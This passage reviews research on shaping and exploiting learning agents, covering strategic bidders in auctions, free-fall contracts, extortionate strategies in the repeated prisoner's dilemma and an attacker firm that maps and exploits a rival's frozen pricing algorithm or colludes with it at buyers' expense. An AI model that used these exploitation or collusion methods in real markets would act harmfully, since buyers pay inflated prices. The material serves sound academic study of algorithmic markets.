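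Simpler learning rules may be enough to prevent manipulation in some auction formats. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, review a result by Kumar and co-authors on repeated first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. In these auctions, bidders cannot be manipulated if they use gradient ascent, adjusting their bids in small steps in the direction that would have paid better, although such rules do not in general have low swap regret. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) studies the same auctions and defines a bidding rule as strategically robust if the seller can't extract more revenue per round than the best one-off mechanism would. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) seeks rules with this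 property for auctions with several bidders.

### How long the buyer can wait

In the same advertising market, the seller can instead be the one learning prices, while the buyer refuses some that it would gain from accepting. In two models of this market, the party that knows the other's rule does the training. Braverman and colleagues assume that the seller plans and the bidder merely reacts, on the grounds that search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices. Amin and colleagues assume that the seller announces its pricing algorithm, and that the buyer studies it and chooses the most profitable response.

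As with the buyer who refused to pay 10, the seller can discourage such training by lowering its price slowly, provided the buyer loses more by waiting than the seller does. Amin and colleagues thought this condition realistic for advertising. An advertiser often wants to reach people who viewed its products in the last few days, and ad space bought long after a film's release is almost worthless to the film's distributor. In their model, the buyer multiplies the value of a gain by γ for each round of delay, while the seller weights all rounds equally. The buyer's horizon is the sum of its weights, 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which is about 100 rounds when γ is 0.99.

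One of their algorithms starts at the highest possible price, 1, and multiplies the price by a factor β after each refusal. It never raises the price again. At a price p, a buyer with value v gains by refusing once more if

γ(v − βp) > v − p

The left side is the discounted value per round of buying at the lower price from the next round on, and the right side is the value per round of buying at the current price from now on. For 10,000 rounds, the recommended β is 100/101, which cuts the price by about 1 per cent after each refusal. The table shows the outcome against a buyer with a value of 1. If that buyer were truthful, it would accept the first price and the seller would earn 10,000.

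| γ | Buyer's horizon (rounds) | Refusals | Price from then on | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.91 | about 9,100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.50 | about 5,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 240 | 0.09 | about 900 |

The seller does well only if the buyer's horizon is short compared with the square root of the number of rounds, which here is 100. Their other algorithm tolerates more patient buyers, whose values may also vary from round to round. It works in phases that double in length. In each phase the seller tests every price on its list for a set number of rounds, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase, ignoring the buyer's answers. The buyer has no reason to lie while its answers are ignored. It can lie during the tests, but it must then give up good purchases, and longer tests make it give up more of them. If the buyer's horizon is about √T, where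 T is the number of rounds, the total loss grows roughly as T to the power 0.71, so the loss per round shrinks as T grows.

Amin and colleagues' result that no seller's algorithm works against a perfectly patient buyer follows from a more general bound. Whatever algorithm the seller uses, there is some buyer against whom the seller loses at least one twelfth of the buyer's horizon multiplied by the highest possible value. A perfectly patient buyer does not discount later rounds, so its horizon is the whole game.

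The proof turns the repeated game into a single sale. The buyer reports its value, and the seller randomly draws a price and whether to sell, with the same frequencies as in the repeated game against a buyer with that value. The buyer was already responding as profitably as it could, so it gains nothing from a false report. But no single sale with truthful reports can collect nearly the full value from every possible buyer, so the seller can't do so in the repeated game either. A seller could learn a patient buyer's values accurately by posting random prices forever, because the buyer would have no reason to lie. But the seller couldn't use those values to set prices, because the buyer would start to lie as soon as prices depended on its answers.

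Later work brought the seller's loss closer to the smallest possible. Mohri and Muñoz Medina showed that algorithms that only lower the price must lose an amount that grows at least as fast as √T, even against impatient buyers. Their own algorithm, which repeats refused prices, comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. *Repeated Contextual Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, by Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, lets the buyer's value depend on a description of each item and limits the loss to the order of T^(2/3).

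### Paying well, then not at all

A contract can let the shaper get work out of a learner without paying for it. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) studied a principal (the party that pays) that hires the same agent in every round. The principal sees whether the project succeeds but not how hard the agent worked, so it can only pay for success.

In a scaled version of their main example, a success is worth 6 to the principal. The agent can idle at no cost and fail, make a half effort at a cost of 1 and succeed half the time, or make a full effort at a cost of 3 and always succeed. A payment of 2 per success is just enough to get half effort, and 4 is just enough to get full effort. Either payment leaves the principal with 2 a round, or 2,000 over 1,000 rounds, and no other fixed payment does better.

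Against a mean-based agent, the principal can offer slightly more than 4 for 500 rounds and nothing for the next 500.

| After round | Record of full effort | Record of half effort | Record of idling | Agent's choice in the rounds just played | Principal's profit so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | Full effort | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | Half effort | 2,500 |

When the payments stop, full effort's record falls by 3 a round and half effort's by only 1. The agent drops to half effort and stays there for 500 unpaid rounds, until half effort's record has also fallen to zero. In each of those rounds the principal gets half a success, worth 3, without paying, and it finishes with a quarter more than the best fixed payment would have earned. The agent finishes with nothing, whereas a steady payment of 4 would have left it with 1,000. Its ordinary regret is zero, because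 idling throughout would also have earned nothing, but idling in just the unpaid half would have saved it 500.

This is probably the clearest formal model of exploited trust. The agent works in each round because it was paid in the past, and the principal profits only because those payments were real. The principal doesn't have to lie or hide the change. The agent sees that it hasn't been paid since the switch, but keeps working because its record counts all 1,000 rounds equally. The model therefore describes an agent that gives equal weight to every round of a long history far better than it describes a person, who would presumably complain or leave after the first few missed payments.

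Guruganesh and colleagues call this plan a free-fall contract. They proved that whenever the principal pays a fixed share of the project's reward, some free-fall contract is the best plan against a mean-based agent. The agent's choice depends on the average payment offered so far. If the principal moves a payment from late to early, the final average stays the same but the average in between is higher, so the agent works harder for the same money. The principal therefore does best by moving all payments to the front. To find the switching date, the principal chooses how far to let the average fall. Here it can fall to 2, the point at which the agent would start to idle, and paying 4 for the first half of the rounds and nothing afterward gives that average.

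With more kinds of outcome, the principal can sometimes gain by varying which outcomes it rewards. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find a case with four actions and four outcomes in which a more elaborate schedule earned the principal at least 0.764 per round, while the best free-fall contract earned at most 0.753.

### When the exploited agent earns more

An agent with no swap regret would limit the principal to what it could earn with its best fixed contract. This limit isn't always good for the agent. Suppose a salesperson can choose among four levels of effort, and the firm pays a commission on sales.

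| Sales per day | Cost of effort | Lowest commission that gets this effort | Firm keeps | Salesperson's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 9 | 0 |
| 40 | 25 | 80% | 8 | 7 |
| 80 | 61 | 90% | 8 | 11 |

The firm's best fixed commission is 10 per cent, which earns it 8,100 over 900 days and leaves the salesperson with no gain. Against a mean-based salesperson, the firm can instead pay slightly over 90 per cent for the first 800 days and nothing for the last 100. The salesperson sells 80 a day until the commission stops and 40 a day afterwards, so the firm makes about 10,400. The salesperson earns 8,800 in the first period and loses 2,500 in the second, for a net gain of 6,300.

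High effort produces much more in total, but a fixed commission generous enough to get it would leave the firm with too small a share. The prospect of 100 unpaid days makes the generous commission worth offering. The firm also chooses to stop after those 100 days, because further unpaid work would bring in only 10 a day, less than its average so far. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that both sides can gain in this way, by factors that grow without limit as the number of effort levels increases, and that such cases persist when the payoffs change slightly. The learner can do worse in auctions, where the seller can take everything.

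### End dates, rivals and what the shaper must know

| | Bidder learns | Seller learns | Worker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | Seller | Buyer | Principal |
| Knowledge of the learner's rule | That it is mean-based | The whole algorithm | That it is mean-based |
| Knowledge of the learner's payoffs | None needed about the item's values | That the seller wants revenue | The cost and chance of success of each effort level |
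| Length of the relationship | Fixed and known | Fixed, with later rounds worth less to the buyer | Fixed and known, or within a known range |
| Learner's alternative | Bid zero | Leave the item unsold | Idle at no cost |

*Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) points out that the general results on repeated games assume the shaper knows the learner's payoffs. This assumption is less restrictive in these markets than it sounds, because the auctioneer's schedule works for any distribution of values, and Guruganesh and colleagues note that a principal could learn an agent's costs and success rates by sampling.

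Uncertainty about the end date is a more serious obstacle, especially for the seller. If the free-item auction stops after 600 rounds, the seller has given away 600 items and earned nothing. It catches up with the earnings from a fixed price only around round 800. The principal risks much less, because it earns the ordinary 2 a round while it is paying well and would lose only the unpaid work if the arrangement ended early.

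If the relationship goes on longer than expected, the principal's advantage shrinks as a percentage of what a fixed contract would have earned. After round 1,000, the principal can return to paying just over 2 per success, which restores half effort and the ordinary profit. Its lead then stays at 500, which is 25 per cent of a fixed contract's earnings at round 1,000 but only 2.5 per cent by round 10,000. To repeat the manoeuvre, the principal would first have to spend money raising the average payment again. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that, for any given percentage lead, the principal cannot guarantee that lead throughout a wide enough range of possible end dates. Some smaller lead is always possible if a known end date would have allowed one.

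A buyer's discount factor can also represent this uncertainty. A γ of 0.99 may mean that the buyer cares less about later purchases, or that the dealings have a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round. An owner could weaken a buyer's incentive to refuse by making it less certain that the buyer will be back.

All three models also leave out rivals. Suppose the agent who stopped being paid could earn a net 0.5 a round in another job, and knew it. The other job's record would stand at 250 when the payments stopped and continue to rise, while the record of half effort fell from 500. The agent would leave after about 167 unpaid rounds instead of working unpaid for 500 rounds. If the other job were worth 1 a round, the agent would leave at once. Competition also protects a learning seller, because a buyer gains nothing by training the seller to lower its minimum price to a level that another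 bidder would beat.

### Principals that learn, and repeated division

In much recent work on contracts, the principal is the learner. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a principal who tries one contract after another and measures its regret against the best single contract in hindsight. Poiani and Bernasconi (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, study a principal who sees only outcomes and doesn't know how costly effort is for the agent. When this cost is fixed, their algorithm estimates it with a noisy binary search and then commits to a contract. Its regret over T rounds grows only as √T. The search resembles that of the seller who halved the price range after each answer, and an agent who looked ahead could presumably mislead the principal in the same way, by making no effort at a payment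 it would otherwise work for, so that its effort seems more costly than it is.

The pricing game is a simple kind of bargaining in which a learner makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. There seems to be much less theory about learners that trade offers and counter-offers over many rounds. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) studies a simplified version of repeated division in which one player offers a high or low share, the other demands a high or low share, and each bases its next move on the other's last one. Such players keep no running totals, so a counterparty can't build a good record over 500 rounds and draw on it for the next 500. It can still influence them from one move to the next through its response to each concession or refusal.

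## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A counterparty that responds only to the last round can still control how it and the other player divide their long-run gains. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For example, a buyer and a supplier who trade by post can each send full value (cooperate) or cheat (defect). If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players earn 1 each instead of 3. When they meet repeatedly, each can base its choice on what the other did before, which makes mutual cooperation possible.

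Researchers had generally assumed that no simple strategy would let one player enforce an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such strategies exist. A player who picks the right probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes forces a linear relation between the two long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. One kind fixes the other player's average at any chosen level from 1 to 3, though no player can fix its own average in this way. The extortionate kind enforces

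s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

where s_X is the extortioner's average payoff, s_Y is its partner's, P is the payoff from mutual defection (here 1), and χ is an extortion factor above 1 that the extortioner chooses.

### A factor of 3

For a factor of 3, Press and Dyson give cooperation probabilities of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. The table shows why they work.

| Last round | Extortioner's gain above 1 | Partner's gain above 1 | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × partner's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in its cooperation |
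|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the extortioner goes from 1 to an expected 11/13, a change of −4/26. Every change is 1/26 of the difference in gains in the same row. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The differences in gains must then average zero as well, so the extortioner gains three times as much as its partner. This holds roughly in shorter games too, because the changes cannot add up to more than 1 in either direction, so the expected total of the differences stays within 26 points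 of zero.

The partner influences how often each outcome occurs, but it can't change this balance. Press and Dyson proved that neither a longer memory nor rapid changes of strategy would help it do so.

If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner stops cooperating with probability 4/26 and resumes with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The partner earns 21/11, or about 1.91, per round, and the extortioner earns 41/11, or about 3.73. A larger extortion factor raises the extortioner's best payoff towards 13/3 but lowers the partner's towards 1, which gives the partner less reason to cooperate.

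### How a partner learns to concede

With an extortion factor of 3, the partner always receives a quarter of the joint gain above mutual defection, so it can raise its own score only by raising the total. Suppose the partner cooperates in a fixed share of rounds, chosen at random.

| Partner cooperates | Extortioner cooperates | Partner's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
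| 25% | 14% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 29% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 46% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 64% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A partner that tries small changes and keeps those that raise its payoff will move down this table to full cooperation. Each step raises the extortioner's payoff by three times as much as the partner's, but the partner learns only from its own payoff.

Real strategies have more than one dimension, and Press and Dyson did not prove that a partner that adjusts its strategy to raise its own score always reaches full cooperation. In their simulations with an extortion factor of 5, the partner could adjust all four of its probabilities, and the extortioner always reached its maximum score of 3.94, while the partner scored 1.59. In *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021), simulated learners reached the end point predicted by a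 theorem even when they changed their strategies in large steps.

The argument assumes a learner that can credit an action with payoffs from later rounds. Suppose both players are defecting, and the partner cooperates once and then goes back to defecting. It immediately loses 1 point. With probability 7/26 the extortioner responds by cooperating, for two rounds on average, and the partner gains 4 points in each of them. The expected gain is about 2.15 points, more than the 1 point it lost. But a learner that credited each payoff only to the action it took in that round would record a 0 for cooperating and a 5 for each defection that met with cooperation, and would learn to defect.

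No-regret learners that choose between cooperating and defecting make a similar comparison. They hold the other side's moves fixed, so defecting always looks better. Such a learner has only two actions, so Deng and colleagues' ceiling limits the extortioner to its Stackelberg value in the one-round game, which is 1. The learner avoids extortion but also earns only about 1, when it could have earned 1.91 by conceding. Some language models reason the same way, and *SODE* (2026) reproduces traces in which a model calculates the expected payoff of a single round and defects.

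### Students against extorting programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested the theory on 60 students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without knowing what the opponent was or how long the game would last. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous. They linked the two players' shortfalls from the mutual-cooperation payoff and took the larger one themselves. Against each of the four programs, a student could expect to earn the most by always cooperating.

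The students cooperated in 67.7 per cent of rounds with the generous programs and in 34.2 per cent with the extortionate ones. With the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. With the extortionate programs, it rose from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent, which could be due to chance, and a third of the students never cooperated in the last ten rounds. The factor-3 extortionate program earned €0.192 a round, while its partners earned about €0.13. The more generous of the two generous programs earned €0.237, and its partners earned even more.

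A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the factor-3 program lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpreted this refusal to cooperate as costly punishment. They doubted that the students had merely lacked time to learn, because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives.

However, simple copying could explain part of the difference. The students cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it had defected. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so a student who copied its moves would eventually get stuck defecting, even without meaning to punish it. The generous programs cooperated after mutual defection 15 or 36 per cent of the time, which gave a copying student a way out. Still, more than half the students said that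 equality had affected their decisions. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* and found that selfish learning could not account for the students' behaviour when income and fairness conflicted.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play about 60 or about 500 rounds against either the factor-3 extortioner or the more generous program. They told half the students that the opponent was a fixed computer program. Extortion earned more than generosity only when the game was long and the students knew they were facing a program. In that condition, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in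 the last 100, and half the extorting programs averaged more than the 3 points a round that steady mutual cooperation would have earned.

Extra time had the opposite effect on students who didn't know what they were playing against, and their cooperation with the extortioner fell over 500 rounds. This difference fits the idea that people resist an opponent they hope to change, but people may also expect less fairness from a machine. Wang and colleagues left open whether people would respond the same way to a human with a fixed strategy. They suggested that firms might use algorithms that play extortionate strategies to raise their profits, and that people facing one could avoid extortion only if they were able to leave.

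### When refusal fails to discipline

Human extortioners can respond to a refusal but may have reasons not to. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played each other for 49 rounds. In some pairs, one designated player would receive a €10 bonus for earning at least 10 per cent more than the partner. In other pairs, either player could win the bonus, and the rest had no bonus.

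Players cooperated in 55 per cent of rounds without a bonus and in 35 per cent with one. The bonus also produced players whose results looked like extortion. Their partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners were no more willing to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds. The protests reduced the extortioners' income from the game to less than generous players earned in the group without a bonus, but the €10 bonus more than made up for the loss. Refusing to cooperate therefore gives a partner little leverage over someone whose reward comes from outside the deal, such as a negotiator whose employer pays a bonus for beating the other side.

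Unequal positions can also make extortion profitable. In one version of the game in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the more powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents on average, while their partners earned 16.1. When the more powerful player didn't extort, both earned an average of 22.1 cents. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation.

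### Two extortioners, or a partner that plans ahead

If two factor-3 extortioners meet, each strategy requires its own gain to be three times the other's. Only gains of zero satisfy both, so each player earns 1. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) uses this to show why extortion can't be the end point of evolution in a single population, since extortioners meet each other more often as extortion spreads. Extortion is more likely to succeed when the two players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because a strategy that spreads only among buyers never meets itself.

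A partner that understands the strategy faces something like an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The partner can refuse to cooperate in the hope that the extortioner will lower its factor. Press and Dyson noted that refusing is futile if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped monitoring the game. If both players know about zero-determinant strategies, they can instead agree to hold each other's payoffs at 3.

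A partner can refuse extortion without always defecting. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) identified fixed strategies, called unbending, that make an extortioner earn less as its factor rises. Suppose the partner uses a generous strategy that keeps its own payoff twice as far below 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, as the extortioner's. An extortioner with a factor of 3 then earns 2.2 and the partner earns 1.4, but both payoffs approach 3 as the factor approaches 1. An extortioner that adjusts its factor to earn more will therefore move towards an equal split.

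Compared with conceding fully, the partner loses about 0.51 a round while it holds out and gains about 1.09 a round once the split is equal. If the change to an equal split came all at once, the partner would come out ahead by holding out as long as the extortioner gave way within roughly the first two thirds of the relationship. Chen and Fu also found that extortion depends on the payoffs. If the players' combined payoff is lower when only one cooperates than when both defect, some strategies can earn more than the extortioner.

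The outcome also depends on who adapts more slowly. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) studied a version in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. A learner that adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff cooperates more whenever the other player is responsive enough, meaning that the learner's cooperation makes the other player at least c/b more likely to cooperate next. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 such learners playing one another. When all the learners adapted at the same rate, they ended up defecting. When the rates varied, the slow learners stayed responsive long enough for the rest to gain by cooperating, and the population learned to return cooperation and forgive some defections.

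### What reinforcement learners discover

Reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour to increase a reward, can discover extortion without being programmed to use it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that agents trained with M-FOS, an opponent-shaping method, did so in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that accounted for others' learning trained against naive learners, which did not. The learning-aware agents found policies close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies and drew the naive learners into unfair cooperation. Against other learning-aware agents, they eventually shifted to cooperation.

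*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) examines the steps separately. The researchers first trained an agent against varied opponents until it could quickly adapt to each one. They then trained a second agent against a fixed copy of the first, and the second learned to extort it. When they trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards more cooperation. These agents could still change, and each had learned to reward the other for cooperating, whereas two fixed extortioners would have held each other to a payoff of 1.

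### Own return, fairness and reputation

A partner that cares only about its own return prefers 1.91 to the 1 it gets from mutual defection, however much the extortioner makes. Suppose instead that the partner also counts each point of the extortioner's lead as a loss of w points. The lead is χ − 1 times the partner's gain over mutual defection, so each point gained is worth only 1 − w(χ − 1) to the partner. At a factor of 3, the partner prefers mutual defection if w is above one half. This limits extortion but doesn't rule it out, because an extortioner that knew w could still demand any factor below 1 + 1/w. If w is 1, for example, the extortioner could gain almost twice as much as its partner.

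A selfish partner might also refuse in order to build a reputation for refusing, either with this extortioner or with others who hear about it. Like the buyer who refused to pay 10, the partner gives up income now to change later offers. This motive disappears when nobody on the other side can learn and weakens as the relationship nears its end. A concern for fairness doesn't depend on either condition, so it makes the partner's refusal more credible, but the partner may also keep losing money to an opponent that will never change.

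McAvoy and colleagues simulated a learner that sometimes accepts a new strategy only if it narrows the gap between the players' payoffs, and otherwise only if it raises their combined payoff. The larger the gap, the more often it applies the first rule, which favours fairness. In a game where cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other's by 2, two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of 100,000 runs. When one of them was replaced by a fairness learner, most runs ended in mutual cooperation. The fairness learner cooperated conditionally until the selfish learner also benefited from cooperating and changed its behaviour. A fixed factor-3 extortioner would not change. Its lead is always twice its partner's gain, so the fairness learner could narrow the gap only by lowering its own payoff.

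## A firm that learns to steer its rival's pricing algorithm

An extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma can fix its strategy in advance because it knows the payoffs. A firm competing with another firm's pricing program usually doesn't know how the program will respond to a given price, but it can try different prices and see. In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) simulated a firm, which they call the attacker, that maps its rival's responses this way and then sets prices to exploit them.

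### The market and the rival's program

In the main experiments, two firms sell the same good online. In each round, both firms see the current pair of prices and set their next prices. The good costs nothing to produce, and each firm chooses among 25 price levels between 0 and 1, which makes 625 possible pairs.

The rival uses Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of scores. The table has one entry for every combination of a situation and an action, in this case a current pair of prices and a next price. Each score estimates the profit from that action plus all later profits, with later profits counting for less. After each round, the program corrects the score it has just used:

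new score = old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation − old score)

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and δ is the weight of the next round relative to this one. Suppose a score is 4, the firm earns 0.3, and the best score in the new situation is 4.2. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the score rises to about 4.04. During training the program sometimes tries random prices, but once it has settled, it always picks the highest-scoring price.

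Rocher and colleagues took three such programs from earlier research by Tesauro and Kephart, by Klein, and by Calvano and co-authors. They trained each program against a copy of itself for up to 10 million rounds, then froze its table and put it in a market with the attacker instead of the copy.

### Finding the most profitable loop

A frozen program always responds to the same pair of prices with the same next price, so the attacker needs to see each response only once. The attacker tries prices at random until it has tried them all at the current pair, then takes the shortest known route to the nearest pair with untried prices. Mapping every pair it could reach took at most 1,753 rounds.

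On the finished map, up to 25 arrows lead from each pair of prices, because the rival's program determines the rival's next price and the attacker chooses its own. Since the number of pairs is finite, the attacker can maximize its long-run profit by repeating the loop with the highest average profit, which a standard algorithm finds.

The best loop may require the attacker to give up a higher profit in the current round. Suppose a rival charging 0.80 responded to a price of 0.76 by dropping to 0.40 for one round, but kept its price at 0.80 when the attacker charged 0.60. If all buyers go to the cheaper seller, charging 0.76 would earn the attacker 0.76 in one round and nothing in the next, for an average of 0.38, while charging 0.60 would earn it 0.60 every round.

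The table compares the results with what two copies of each program earned against each other.

| Rival's program | How buyers choose | Two copies of the program | Rival under attack | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | All buy from the cheaper seller | 0.002 and 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.600 |
| Klein | All who buy choose the cheaper seller, but fewer buy at higher prices | 0.091 and 0.091 | 0.000 | 0.243 |
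| Calvano and co-authors | The cheaper seller gets more buyers, but not all | 0.278 and 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.363 |

The first two rivals made no profitable sales. The third kept most of its income because some buyers in its market stay with a seller that charges more. It earned 0.229, close to the roughly 0.22 that each firm would earn in that market if both chose their best price given the other's.

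The attacker needed no access to the rival's code, only the prices both firms posted and its own sales. But it also faced a rival that had stopped learning. Rocher and colleagues trained the rival before the attacker arrived, so the attack exploited a policy the rival had already learned and did not alter it. If the rival had still been updating its table, its losses would have changed its behaviour. With Calvano and co-authors' settings, each round without a sale would take 0.75 per cent off the rival's score for staying at the same pair of prices. The score would halve in about 90 rounds, and another price would probably overtake it.

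Rocher and colleagues suggest that an attacker that arrived earlier could choose its prices during the rival's training so that the rival learned always to charge high prices, but they did not test this. Such an attack would be much closer to the refusing buyer's method, which worked because the seller was still learning.

A competitor can also steer a simple pricing rule. In 2011, two sellers' programs on Amazon raised the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. One program always charged 1.270589 times the other's price. Rocher and colleagues point out that a competitor who understood such a rule could have led the program to the highest price buyers would pay and kept it there.

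### When the rival retrains

A firm whose profit suddenly falls to zero will probably change its program or switch it off. Rocher and colleagues therefore let the rival retrain against the attacker. Once the rival had settled again, the attacker mapped its new policy and repeated the attack. They continued this arms race for ten episodes.

Against Tesauro and Kephart's program, the attacker made high profits during three episodes, after which both firms earned nothing. Buyers in that market always buy from the cheaper seller, whatever the price, so zero profit means they were getting the good at cost. Klein's program recovered some profit each time it retrained, and the attacker profited each time it attacked, but both firms' profits shrank over time. With Calvano and co-authors' program, both firms also earned less after the first episode. Retraining took away much of the attacker's advantage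 but still left the rival with low profits.

In these experiments, the rival learns from the attacker's prices, but the attacker doesn't choose those prices to influence what the rival learns. It waits for the rival to finish learning and then looks for new weaknesses.

Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, built an attacker, new to the market, that can adapt to a change in its rival's pricing without relearning from scratch. It replaces the table of scores with a neural network that takes in the last ten rounds. The network learns from 4,000 older observations and 400 recent ones, and draws more heavily on the recent ones when the attacker's profit falls. When the researchers forced the established firm's price down to just above the competitive level, the attacker lowered its own price at once, and it adapted again when the firm's old policy returned. It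 took longer to train than Rocher and colleagues' attacker. Because the researchers imposed the price change, the test doesn't show how the attacker would fare against a rival that was learning to resist it.

Grondin and colleagues also trained two ordinary Q-learners that reduced their random exploration at different speeds. The one that kept exploring longer earned more in the long run, because it could still adapt after the other had settled. A firm that freezes its program early to save the cost of experiments may therefore leave it vulnerable to a competitor whose program keeps exploring.

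### Paying the rival to leave its program alone

The attacker can avoid the arms race by letting the rival profit too. In a second strategy, which Rocher and colleagues call adversarial collusion, the attacker searches for the loop with the highest average of the two firms' profits. It can't see the rival's profit, but can estimate it if the firms have the same costs and buyers treat them alike. For example, the attacker can use its own profit from charging 0.40 when the rival charged 0.60 to estimate what the rival would earn with the prices reversed.

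| Rival's program | Each firm's profit | Both firms together | Two copies of the program together | Rounds needed to find the best shared loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.005 | 420 |
| Klein | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 438 |
| Calvano and co-authors | 0.255 | 0.510 | 0.511 | 1,451 |

After 1,451 rounds, the attacker had found the best loop from every possible starting pair. If a program changed its price every three to five minutes, as Uber reportedly does, that would take three to five days. Many programs used by Amazon sellers change prices hundreds or thousands of times a day. The attacker may lose money while it experiments, but it could limit the loss by experimenting at night, when there are fewer sales.

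Only the first market shows a large increase over what the programs earned against their own copies. In the other two, the copies reached about the same joint profit without an attacker. In those markets, the attack lets one firm get this result alone, using a different program from its rival's.

Both strategies come at buyers' expense. Rocher and colleagues illustrate the first market with a prescription drug that costs €1 to supply. Under the exploitative strategy, the rival asks €21, the attacker asks €16, and all 100 buyers choose the attacker. Under the shared strategy, both firms charge €16, so buyers pay the same price and the firms split the profit equally. In the second market, illustrated by access to scientific articles, the price is €12 under the exploitative strategy and €6 under the shared strategy, and more people buy at the lower price.

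The researchers compare these prices with the prices of a firm that sells at cost, which can exaggerate the harm. In their third example, hotel rooms that cost €50 to provide sell for €83 under the shared strategy. But the demand formula implies that ordinary competition would put the price at about €74, because a hotel that charged slightly more than the other would still keep some of its guests.

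The shared strategy harms buyers more, mainly because it can last. Against Tesauro and Kephart's program, the attacker earns 0.600 a round by exploiting the rival and 0.300 by sharing. If the attacker's profits from exploitation ended once the rival noticed and intervened, sharing would earn more in total whenever the attacker expected to stay in the market more than twice as long as the rival would take to notice.

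Rocher and colleagues also tried to hide the exploitation by keeping the rival's profit within 0.04 of what it had earned before. The attacker then made 0.600, 0.186 and 0.360 in the three markets. The first figure is as high as it was without this constraint because that rival had been earning almost nothing. The researchers still thought the shared strategy would be more stable, since a firm might notice that its competitor was earning far more.

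With two rivals, the attacker earned 0.280, 0.238 and 0.277, more than either rival in each case. Sharing worked poorly in the first market, where no firm earned more than 0.044. Adding a third firm also raises the number of price combinations from 625 to 15,625, so mapping becomes impractical in larger markets without a method that generalises from a few observations.

### High prices without threats

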